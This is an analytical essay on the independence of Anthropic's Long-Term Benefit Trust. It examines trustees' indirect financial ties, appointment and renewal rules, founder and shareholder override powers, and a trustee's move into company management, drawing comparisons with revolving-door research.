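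4. The trustee therefore has a financial reason to prefer some decisions to others, despite owning nothing in the company.

The third step holds even if everyone behaves well. If the founders were perfectly fair and never considered how a grantee had voted, a 10% fall in the share price would still reduce their pledged giving by about $11 billion. A trustee who believed that the money would save many lives might hesitate to elect a director likely to delay a profitable model, even with no thought of personal gain. The Trust's purpose includes the interests of the people Anthropic affects, so the trustee could even regard taking the donations into account as part of the job.

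Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that these ties are too diffuse to influence anyone. A sum of this size would be spread over many years and perhaps thousands of organisations, most of which have other donors. Each trustee has one vote in a group that chooses four of seven directors, and the effect of any one choice on the share price is usually impossible to predict. Founders who have publicly promised to give their money away would also look bad if they punished a charity for its chief executive's vote. And if every possible future gift counted as a conflict, hardly anyone who runs a serious charity, university or research institute could be a trustee.

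The reply is persuasive for Bernanke and Stubbs. Their institutions are large, other people there raise the money, and a gift to a neighboring economics or physics department would make little difference to either man. Oracle is a possible counterexample because its professors were just as secure, but they had to decide whether to accuse particular donors of wrongdoing. Choosing a director is ordinarily less personal, although removing one for not standing up to Amodei would be just as personal.

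The reply is weaker for the chief executive of a smaller organisation, because a single gift could be a large part of its income. For a charity with revenue of $30 million, Nasdaq's limit is $1.5 million, about one part in 75,000 of the founders' pledge. A gift too small for the donor to notice could therefore exceed the limit and matter a great deal to the charity. The fact that no gift has arrived yet does not help much, since Ellison's possible future gifts were also part of the background in Oracle. Indirect money therefore does not disqualify chief executives as a group, but it does create a conflict once a gift is large for the recipient or under discussion. A trustee in that position could disclose the conflict and abstain from votes that affect the donor.

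The best-documented indirect financial tie involves a former trustee, Jason Matheny, and shows how hard such ties are to interpret. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021. He is also the main donor behind the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year. Matheny was both RAND's chief executive and a trustee in 2023. An investor in Anthropic was thus an important source of money for a trustee's employer.

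There is no evidence that the grants affected anything Matheny did as a trustee. Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, so the grants did not depend on Anthropic's share price, and RAND is large enough that $15 million was a small part of its income. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic attributed his departure to RAND's policy work, not its donors. RAND advises governments on AI rules, so its head could hardly help choose the directors of a company subject to those rules. Anthropic thus accepted that a trustee's employer could create a conflict of interest even if the trustee had no shares.

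Anthropic's July announcement, UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* mention no gifts from Anthropic, its founders, its staff or its investors to the employers of the four sitting trustees. The only institutional link that Anthropic has published is that two of the advisers it thanked for helping to design the Trust, Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, had ties to Harvard Law School. This link is slight, because Stubbs is in the physics department.

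Appointment notices rarely list donations, so their absence there proves little. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, support many research institutes in Washington, probably including some that employ trustees. The four institutions' donor lists and annual accounts would be a better source for past gifts, but they would not show whether anyone has discussed a future one.

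## How trustees are chosen, renewed, removed and overridden

A trustee with no money at stake can still come under pressure from the people who choose trustees, decide who stays, or could abolish their seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Trust, and the sitting trustees choose and renew the rest. The seven co-founders can end the Trust if they all agree and enough other shareholders vote with them.

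### The first five and their successors

Anthropic said its board chose the founding trustees, while Time reported that the company's executives picked them for expertise in fields the co-founders considered important. The accounts overlap because Dario and Daniela Amodei were executives as well as directors. Neither account mentions an outside body with a vote.

Later trustees are elected by the trustees in office at the time. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors appoint their successors. Lawyers call such a group self-perpetuating. But the Trust's documents require the trustees to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and to consider their views.

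The trustees must consult the company about candidates, but it has no veto, so they could appoint someone Dario Amodei objected to. That candidate might then decline, since trustees depend on the company for much of their information and few people want to start a job with the chief executive against them. The company's influence also depends on when it is consulted. It might hear a single name a week before the vote, or it might draw up the list from which the trustees choose, and either would count as consultation. Anthropic's announcements name only the successful candidate, so they do not show whether the company has ever opposed anyone or whether the trustees have ever appointed someone it opposed.

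The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because trustees elect most of the directors and directors advise on new trustees. A director could therefore recommend someone who will later vote on whether to keep that director.

Turnover has left fewer trustees whom the company picked directly. The company had picked all three trustees who chose Richard Fontaine in 2025: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. By the time Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, Shah was the only one of the three sitting trustees whom the company had picked. The company's indirect influence probably fades more slowly, because people tend to choose successors whose judgment resembles their own, and the company still gives its opinion on each appointment.

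### What a one-year term means

In 2023, trustees had one-year terms, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley and colleagues explain that the short term makes trustees re-evaluate each other often. The 2023 accounts mention no limit on the number of terms, and Shah has served for more than three years.

If the one-year rule has applied throughout, and terms run from the dates when Anthropic announced the appointments, the trustees have renewed a colleague eight times: Shah three times, Bahl and Robinson twice each, and Fontaine once. There is no known case of a refusal, but outsiders might not recognise one. Anthropic said that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they chose to leave or that the others chose not to renew them. The news came in January, which is also a little odd, because a one-year term that began in September 2023 would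 end in September, as would any renewal. The terms may run from different dates, or Anthropic may have announced the departures months after they happened.

Short terms make it easy for a group to drop a member who stops attending or turns out to be a poor judge of people, but also one who dissents. Suppose one of four trustees wants to remove a director whom the chief executive trusts, and the other three disagree. When that trustee's term ends, at most a year later, the three can decline to renew it without accusing their colleague of anything. If the trustee can't vote on the renewal and a simple majority decides, only two of the other three need to vote against it.

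Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, have 14-year terms, and the law bars anyone who has served a full term from another. Governors therefore have little reason to please whoever makes the next appointment, but a bad appointee can stay for a long time. Anthropic's design puts more trust in the trustees as a group and gives individual trustees less protection.

That protection also depends on whether the duty to consult covers renewals. The 2023 description refers to "appointments of Trustees", which could include reappointments. If renewals are covered, the chief executive gives a non-binding opinion each year on people whose job includes choosing the directors who supervise him. The trustees know his opinion before they vote.

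### Removal before the end of a term

Morley and colleagues do not mention Anthropic having any power to dismiss an individual trustee, and none of the five departures is known to have been a dismissal. If the trustees can remove a colleague mid-term, that power would come from the trust agreement.

Delaware law also allows the Court of Chancery to remove a trustee who has breached the trust or is unfit to serve. The parties with a stated right to enforce the Trust are the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders. Such a right ordinarily lets the holder ask a court to make trustees follow the terms of the trust, but not to dictate how they use their discretion. These stockholders could sue trustees who sold their votes to a rival company, for example, but would have a poor case against trustees who chose a cautious scientist as a director over a candidate with a sales background.

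The vagueness of the Trust's purpose makes such a suit even harder to win. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a company's public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than its profits. Trustees who can defend how they balance profit, mission and the interests of affected people are therefore unlikely to lose in court, even if they give safety too little weight.

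### Whether self-selection makes the trustees independent

The argument for letting trustees choose their successors is that whoever fills the seats can pick people who will vote a certain way, so investors should not fill the seats of a body that is supposed to resist them. A buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have no vote on who becomes a trustee, and neither would a president or a minister who wanted a more compliant AI company.

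This is a good argument against packing by outsiders. It is much weaker against influence from inside the company, because the founders made the first appointments and still have a say in later ones. Research on company boards gives some idea of how much that might matter.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the finance researchers Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen called a director "co-opted" if the director had joined the board after the current chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors may feel loyal to the person who was in charge when they arrived. They measured the share of each board's directors who were co-opted. In a sample of large and medium-sized American listed companies from 1996 to 2010, the average was a little under one half.

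As the score rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company performed badly. The chief executive's pay rose without a matching increase in its link to performance, and the company invested more. The proportion of directors who were both formally independent and had arrived before the chief executive was a better predictor of how well a board monitored management than the usual measure, the proportion of independent directors. A director can therefore pass an independence test like Nasdaq's and still be a weak monitor.

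Good chief executives keep their jobs longer because they deserve to, and they collect more co-opted directors over that time, so the directors may not be what protects them. Coles and his colleagues tried to separate the two explanations, partly by looking at the early 2000s, when new stock-exchange rules forced some companies to add independent directors. That helps, but the evidence still comes from observing companies rather than from a controlled experiment.

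The measure doesn't work well for the Trust. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, so all nine trustees arrived after him and the Trust has had the maximum score of 1 since its first day. But any body that a founder creates would get that score while the founder remains in charge, however good it is. Measuring from Shah's arrival may be more informative, since he has been a trustee throughout and had a vote on every appointment. Three of the four trustees in October 2026 joined after him, which gives a score of 0.75.

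Loyalty to Shah would be harmful only if Shah were unwilling to confront the company. The study's main lesson for the Trust is that who finds and recommends the candidates may matter more than the formal vote. Anthropic could address much of this concern by stating who first proposed each new trustee and whether the company had objected to anyone on the shortlist.

### Who could override the Trust before the listing

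Anthropic never intended the Trust to be unchangeable. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making important changes to it:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

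Only a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can override the trustees. The company's lawyers called this power "a kind of failsafe" and said the required majority would increase as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

The lawyers gave no percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* made them public in 2024 by quoting the charter. Willison credits Stein-Perlman with obtaining the company's certificates from Delaware and sharing them online. The charter set two alternative thresholds, and both rose in November 2025, one year after the Trust became entitled to its majority. In the table below, preferred stock means the shares that investors usually receive in private funding rounds, and Series A was Anthropic's first such round. The last row gives the arrangement after the stock-market listing, as described in NPR's *Anthropic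 says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

| Period | Founders | Other holders | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Majority of their voting common stock | Majority of Series A, and majority of other voting preferred stock | 75% of all votes |
| From November 2025 | 75% of their voting common stock | 50% of Series A, and 75% of other voting preferred stock | 85% of all votes |
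| After the listing | All seven | Majority of shareholders with voting rights | None reported |

Amazon and Google did not count toward these percentages. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that neither company held voting shares, and that the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, also carried no votes. Excluding nonvoting shares kept Amazon and Google out of any override, but it also meant that fewer shareholders had to agree to one.

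Changing the Trust's section of the charter also required the support of at least 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken it. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. Trustees who expected such a vote could also replace their directors first. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust a lot of protection against changes to the charter, though not necessarily against changes to the separate trust agreement.

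The percentages could also seem more precise than they are, because a company can change who makes up the 75% or 85% by issuing new voting shares. The charter required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock carrying half or more of the total votes. Five days is not long for busy people to meet, take legal advice and replace directors. Smaller sales did not trigger this protection, though they could still have tipped a close vote.

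Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. In the new version, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement.

It matters which document contains this override power. Under Delaware law, a company's board must normally approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. An override in the trust agreement can avoid the need for board approval.

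### Ending the Trust after the listing

According to NPR, dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. A single founder can therefore block dissolution, whereas on ordinary matters any four of the seven can direct the founders' Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

The new rule requires slightly more agreement among the founders, and less among other shareholders, than the class-by-class route that applied from November 2025. That route required the consent of holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, which meant six of the seven founders if their holdings were roughly equal, as they are now. Investors in two other categories also had to agree, one of them by 75%. The new rule replaces those investor votes with a bare majority of shareholders. Unless the new agreement raises the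 threshold later, Anthropic has dropped the idea of a supermajority that grows as its technology becomes more powerful.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, like Mowshowitz, thinks the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. He gave NPR the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

The employees may matter if the founders try to dissolve the Trust. Suppose the Trust's directors delay a model and all seven founders respond by trying to dissolve the Trust. The founders meet their own condition, so the result depends on the shareholders' vote. Which shares count in that vote makes a large difference, but NPR's summary leaves this open.

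If the Class F share counts, the founders have about 61% of the vote, including their personal shares. They would win the shareholder vote without anyone else's support, so it would add nothing to the requirement that the seven agree.

If only Class A shares count, the seven founders need other shareholders' votes to reach a majority. Financial Express lists their holdings after the offering, totaling about 1.68 billion shares. Each founder has about 3.2% of the class, which implies a total of roughly 7.5 billion shares and gives the seven about 22% of the votes. A majority of all the shares is 3.75 billion, so they would need about 2.07 billion more, or 36% of everyone else's shares.

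Employees might be able to supply the votes the founders need. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about 2.6 billion shares at the closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If that estimate excludes the founders' equity and is all voting stock, the founders would win with about four-fifths of the employees' shares. If it includes the founders' equity, the other employees have only about 0.9 billion shares, and even with all of them the founders would need more than a billion from outside investors. Any options and unvested shares in the estimate would lower the employees' vote total further, since they have value but normally no votes.

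Employees also hold Class E stock, which, according to Anthropic's prospectus, carries votes only on "certain limited matters". If ending the Trust is one of those matters, employees would have votes beyond those of their Class A shares, which would explain why both Mowshowitz and Tallarita mention employees. Founders who could win the shareholder vote with the Class F share would not need allies, so the vote most likely excludes the Class F share and includes Class E. The terms of the two classes in the company's filings would confirm or refute this inference from the commentary.

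Giving employees a say may not make the override easier to use. Anthropic's staff could side with the founders, since they have large sums at stake, and OpenAI's staff helped bring back Sam Altman after its board dismissed him. But many people joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, as Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told NPR. They might side with the trustees if the founders' case for releasing a model looked weak. A vote on abolishing the Trust would also attract a lot of attention, which would discourage founders who have built the company's reputation on safety.

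If the founders did win, other voters would have to fill the Trust's four board seats. If those seats passed to the general vote, the founders would choose all seven directors. According to a Reuters report on KSL.com, Anthropic has planned for the disappearance of the Trust's Class T stock, and its directors would remain bound by the public benefit provisions. Those provisions would still require directors to balance profit against other interests, but no separate group could remove directors for doing it badly.

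The founders' role should diminish as they leave the company, though how this affects the override is less clear. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC. If the rule on dissolving the Trust also counts only continuing founders, each departure removes a possible veto and would make it easier for the rest to agree. If it counts all seven original founders, one who had left on bad terms could block dissolution indefinitely.

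### A possible check on the Trust's fourth director

The founders may also be able to limit the Trust without a shareholder vote. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth. According to the article, the founders will probably control that committee.

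This claim comes from HeadTopics, a news aggregator, and other accounts simply give the Trust four seats, so it needs checking against the charter. It is still plausible, because Anthropic's prospectus says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee in question.

If the claim is correct, the Trust controls three of the seven seats on its own and needs the committee's agreement to fill the fourth, which would give it a majority. By refusing every nominee, the committee could leave that seat empty and the board split three to three. As loops reads the charter in force in early October 2026, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the changes made for the listing, refusing nominees could give the chief executive,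 Dario Amodei, the deciding vote. Trustees could protect themselves by agreeing with the committee on a fourth director before any dispute began, because removing that person would also require the committee's consent.

### The charge that the Trust may be powerless

Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the override in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the conditions for doing so. He concluded that public information was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked, but he did not claim to know that the Trust was a sham. The override could constrain trustees even if stockholders never used it, because trustees might avoid a confrontation they expected to lose.

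He also thought the secrecy itself suggested that the details would look bad, since Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages. The suspicion was reasonable, but the secrecy was weak evidence for it because companies keep many harmless contracts private out of habit. When he later obtained the charter, he found no major problem in it and counted that as a small point in Anthropic's favour. He still thought that the thresholds had been fairly low until November 2025 and that the trust agreement held the most important answers.

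His requests were specific. He wanted Anthropic to:

- publish the trust agreement, or at least let an independent auditor read it and report on it;
- explain how the Trust and its powers could change;
- promise to announce any such changes;
- state whether and when the Trust had elected directors.

Anthropic has since met part of this list of requests. loops was still asking for the trust agreement on 7 October 2026, but Rijo found it among the exhibits to the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Outsiders can now check the rules on terms, removal and dissolution, which they previously knew only from summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. No one has reported that Anthropic has published the voting agreement, which loops also requested. Even if that agreement ended with the listing, it could show whether the trustees had a free choice when they elected the directors who were already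 on the board.

Anthropic's defence of the override has changed over time. In 2023, its lawyers said that the failsafe protected stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions, and called the whole Trust an experiment. In its 2026 prospectus, as quoted in a Reuters report on KSL.com, the company cited the need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Both reasons have some merit. Without an override, a handful of people who choose their own successors would control most of a very powerful company's board for as long as they liked, and a foreign government or a determined faction might find four or five people easier to capture than a whole company. Stein-Perlman himself accepted that someone else should perhaps be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

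The reasons do not explain why the founders should hold the veto. Shareholders cannot use the current override unless every founder agrees, so it gives them little protection against trustees whom the founders like. It mainly protects the founders, who manage the company that the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. Anthropic answers that the seven founders are unusually committed to its mission, and they have at least pledged much of their wealth to charity. But a founder who believed that the trustees were endangering the mission would have just as strong a motive to dissolve the Trust as one who wanted a higher share price.

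*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence. The listing has made the charge about investors harder to defend, at least for the formal rules, because outside shareholders cannot choose a trustee or end the Trust by themselves. It is also too strong to call the Trust "powerless" while a single founder can block a dissolution and the founders may need thousands of employees to vote with them. Trustees are formally quite secure if even one founder supports them, but they could lose their powers in a single vote if they oppose all seven. The public would most need them to keep those powers when a united management is in a hurry to release a model.

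## Why trustees leave, and what joining the company does to independence

There is no sign that any trustee lost a seat because of a dispute with the founders. Of the five people who have left Anthropic's Trust, two left because the role conflicted with other work, two left at what the company called the end of their terms, and one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to work for Anthropic. Cuéllar's departure is the hardest to reconcile with the Trust's independence because trustees choose most of the directors who oversee the company's executives, and he became one of those executives.

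### The four who did not join Anthropic

Anthropic said that Jason Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran. He already ran RAND when Anthropic's board chose him, so something probably made the problem more pressing while he was a trustee. It may have been President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. In December 2023, the month Matheny left, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order. As long as he held both posts, people could ask whether RAND's advice on AI rules was meant to help or hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's announcements suggest that he served for three months, but if he started in June, as Shah did according to Financial Express, he served for about six.

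Paul Christiano left the Trust to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, then a new government body that tested advanced models. A few months later, the institute agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their new models. Christiano could hardly have done that job while choosing directors for Anthropic. His move gives little reason to doubt his independence as a trustee, because the government had no commercial reason to reward him for being lenient with Anthropic.

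Less is known about why Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement said that their terms had ended and included a statement from each. Bahl had been "impressed by the seriousness" with which the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson was glad that Anthropic remained in the hands of people who cared about its mission. They may well have meant it, but people leaving a post usually say something warm in the organisation's announcement, whether they are content, exhausted or quietly at odds with management.

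A trustee who leaves now gives up $400,000 a year in cash, according to Financial Express's report on Anthropic's prospectus. Neil Buddy Shah receives another $25,000 as chair. The base pay alone is more than three times Nasdaq's $120,000 limit on what independent directors may receive from the company beyond their board fees. Trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay may not depend on the company's profits or actions, so management would find it hard to use the fee to reward a particular vote. The article does not say when the current rate began, so earlier trustees may have received less.

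### How Cuéllar moved from the Trust to the company

When Cuéllar became a trustee on 21 January 2026, he had already arranged to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July for Stanford University, where he would run a research centre for the behavioural sciences and a scholarship programme. Anthropic mentioned this in its announcement.

Cuéllar was still a trustee on 9 July, when Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment and described the trustees as independent of its management. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, named Cuéllar as one of them. On 4 August, 26 days later, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. Its announcement lists the directorship of the Stanford centre among the posts he had held in recent years, so he may have left that job very soon after starting it.

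Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, according to a Reuters article in Business Standard. Amodei chairs Anthropic's board and had publicly welcomed him to the Trust in January. His new job is to manage the company's relations with governments, which were poor at the time. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses, and the Trump administration had temporarily banned the company from selling two of its best models to foreigners. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic had chosen a consensus builder who knew both government and AI.

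Anthropic said that Cuéllar had stepped down to join the company and that the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". It did not mention a waiting period. Neither Anthropic nor Reuters reported who first suggested the job, when the talks began, or whether Cuéllar stopped taking part in the Trust's business during the talks. Anthropic's announcement quotes Cuéllar and Amodei but not Shah, who had spoken for the Trust when Cuéllar joined it.

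The move seems to have attracted little public criticism. The only outsider Reuters quoted, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, is a friend of Cuéllar's and expected him to be open-minded toward the administration. Kahn mentioned the move in October without comment. In a post that month, loops called for much more openness about the Trust but did not mention the move.

### Whether the job influenced his decisions as a trustee

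A critic could make any of three claims about the move, and each needs different evidence:

- Cuéllar's own decisions as a trustee favoured management because he wanted a job. To support this, a critic would need to know when he began to consider working at Anthropic, how he voted afterwards, and whether his vote changed a result.
- The prospect of a job could bias any trustee. This depends on how overseers in similar positions behave, and on whether trustees have a realistic chance of a job at the company.
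- The move makes the Trust look less independent. For this it is enough that a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would trust the body less.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar's decisions were biased. While he was a trustee, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, took one of the board seats that the Trust fills, and Jay Kreps resigned from another. Kreps's departure in May left six directors, and by loops's reading of the charter, Dario Amodei could break a tie among them. Management might therefore have welcomed a delay in replacing Kreps. But the seat was still empty on 7 October, two months after Cuéllar left, so his hopes of a job do not explain the delay well.

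The Stanford plan also counts in his favour. Someone who already expects to join a company does not usually commit publicly to running two university programmes, so the offer probably came later, perhaps after his last vote. Any views he shared with Anthropic's managers could also predate the offer. In 2025 he co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that protects AI whistleblowers and requires large developers to report on their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. If he later sided with management on a question of policy, he may already have held that view.

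Even complete minutes might not settle the matter, because they would not show how he would have voted without the prospect of a job. The date the talks began would be more useful and much easier to publish. If they began after 9 July, they could have affected very little of what he did as a trustee. If they began in March, it would matter a great deal whether he took part in choosing Narasimhan, who joined the board in April.

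### Evidence on overseers who might want a job

The difference in pay is large enough that a trustee could think about a job at the company before receiving an offer. In February 2026 Anthropic granted its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about 1.86 million restricted stock units (promises of shares that depend on continued employment), according to Financial Express. At the offering price of $83, those shares would be worth about $155 million, or more than 380 years of a trustee's fee. Cuéllar's pay is not public, and he may have received far less because he took a different job and joined after the company's value had risen sharply. But executives can usually own shares, which trustees cannot do while they serve.

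Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for this kind of influence among American patent examiners, some of whom later work for the law firms that file the applications they judge. Examiners approved applications from their future employers over a tenth more often than they approved similar ones from other firms. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that the examiners were keeping their options open rather than repaying a particular offer. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less, a sign that the patents were weaker.

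Cuéllar joined the company he had overseen, whereas the patent examiners joined firms that represented the applicants. His position is closer to that of credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other companies.

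The prospect of a job can also make overseers stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) tracked the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough the outcomes were by the money recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on the whole, achieved tougher outcomes than their colleagues, though the pattern was less clear among lawyers based in Washington. The likely explanation is that defence firms want to hire skilled lawyers, and SEC lawyers show their skill by winning cases against companies.

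Much therefore depends on what the future employer wants, and here a trustee looks more like the credit analysts than the prosecutors. A law firm that hires a tough prosecutor gains a tough advocate, and it was never the prosecutor's target. Anthropic's managers would be hiring someone who had been tough on them. They might admire that, particularly at a company that markets itself on safety, but few executives want to hire someone who tried to replace their board.

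None of these overseers did quite the same work as a trustee. Patent examiners decide many cases a year, mostly out of public view, so a small bias in each one adds up. The trustees choose a handful of directors together, and a colleague might notice if one of them kept favouring management's preferred candidates. A job at Anthropic is also unlikely to tempt every trustee. Bernanke, for example, is in his seventies and has already held one of the most powerful jobs in economics. Still, the claim that the prospect of a job could bias a trustee is fairly well supported, and Cuéllar's move has made it more relevant, because every future trustee will know that such a move is possible.

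### What the move does to the Trust's appearance

Auditors of companies' accounts must be independent and also appear independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept an auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. An auditor who fails that test may have done honest work, but investors cannot watch the audit, so they need some reason to trust it.

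Outsiders cannot watch the trustees at work. They can see that Anthropic called its trustees independent of management on 9 July and hired one of them, Cuéllar, into management on 4 August. Even someone who thinks well of him might now wonder how separate the two groups were. The damage to confidence in the trustees' independence is moderate, because he gave up his seat rather than hold both posts, and his decision to join can be read as an endorsement from someone who had seen the company up close. That endorsement is good for Anthropic, but the public needs trustees who notice when the company's leaders are wrong.

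Anthropic could easily have reduced the damage, and still could, by publishing the date talks began and saying whether Cuéllar abstained from then on.

### Waiting periods for auditors and bank examiners

American law treats this kind of move as a risk. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that several of its finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm during the year before the current audit began. The auditor may take the job at any time, but the accounting firm loses the client if the move comes too soon, so it has a strong reason to keep watch over its staff.

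The rule would not have covered Cuéllar even if it applied to trustees, because he does not prepare accounts. A version for the Trust would have to cover senior jobs in the areas trustees care about, such as safety and public policy, which would include his. But the penalty would not work well for the Trust. A company can find another auditor for a year, but Anthropic has only one Trust, and suspending it would harm the public.

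The rule for bank examiners fits better because it binds the individual. In 2002 a federal examiner took a job at Riggs Bank in Washington, which he had supervised, and Senate investigators later found serious failures in the bank's controls on money laundering. Congress then barred senior examiners from working for a bank for one year after leaving government if they had been responsible for it for at least two months of their last year there. Violators face a fine, an industry ban of up to five years, or both. Cuéllar's seven months as a trustee would have been long enough to trigger a similar rule. His new job was announced less than four weeks after the last date on which he is known to have been a trustee.

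A year's delay between leaving the Trust and joining the company helps by making the job less attractive to a serving trustee and by giving a former trustee's personal influence time to fade. That influence matters because a former trustee knows which directors his old colleagues doubted, and might persuade those colleagues more easily than other executives could. Cuéllar's influence is probably small, since only Shah and Richard Fontaine had worked with him on the Trust for more than a few weeks.

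A delay does less to address the weeks in which a trustee is discussing a job. Federal law deals with that period separately, by forbidding government officials to take part in any matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating for work. An official can usually hand the matter to a colleague and continue with other work, but nearly every decision the Trust makes concerns Anthropic. Under the same rule, a trustee in serious talks would have to step aside completely. That would be a considerable loss on a Trust of three or four people, though the rule would at least make the trustee tell the others early.

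Anthropic could introduce a waiting period without restricting trustees if it promised, ideally in the trust agreement, not to employ anyone for a year after they leave the Trust. Under such a promise, the company would have had to manage without Cuéllar until August 2027, during its worst quarrel with the government so far. The promise might also put off a few candidates, but the Trust has some reason to be wary of people who would decline a seat because they could not go straight from it to a job at Anthropic.

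### Short service and long service

Cuéllar, the only trustee to join management, did so after seven months, while Shah has served for more than three years without doing so. This fits poorly with the theory that frequent turnover should make a body like the Trust harder to capture. The theory assumes that loyalty to managers takes time to develop, and that a new trustee has no old friendships with them and no past choices to defend. One case proves little, but it suggests that short service doesn't replace a rule about trustees taking jobs at the company.

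Turnover also makes it harder for trustees to remember what directors said they would do before they were appointed. Shah is probably the only sitting trustee who took part in choosing Reed Hastings as a director in 2025. To judge whether Hastings had done what he said he would, the other three would have to rely on Shah's account or on any notes taken at the time.

Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found in *Zombie Board* (2018) that the value of American listed companies rose with the average tenure of their outside directors, up to around a decade, and then fell. Acquisitions, financial reporting and chief executives' pay followed a similar curve. Because strong companies might simply keep their directors longer, Huang and Hilary also looked at directors who had died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best level, and to fall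 when it moved the average further away.

The four trustees in place at the end of October 2026 had served for an average of about 16 months, counting Shah from June 2023. The study measured shareholders' wealth, which is only part of what trustees protect, and boards meet in different conditions from the Trust. But 16 months is so far short of a decade that the experience trustees gain by staying would almost certainly help the Trust more than any staleness would hurt it. Even Shah has served far less than the nine years after which a director's independence comes into question under Britain's corporate governance code.

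Staff could preserve some of the knowledge that departing trustees take with them. Financial Express reports that Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. At current rates, the trustees' fees for that period would total about $1 million. Some of the remaining $7 million or so may pay for lawyers, researchers or an office that keeps records as trustees change, or the Trust may be holding it in reserve. Permanent staff who answer to the trustees would make turnover much less harmful and give new members someone to ask besides Shah and the company.

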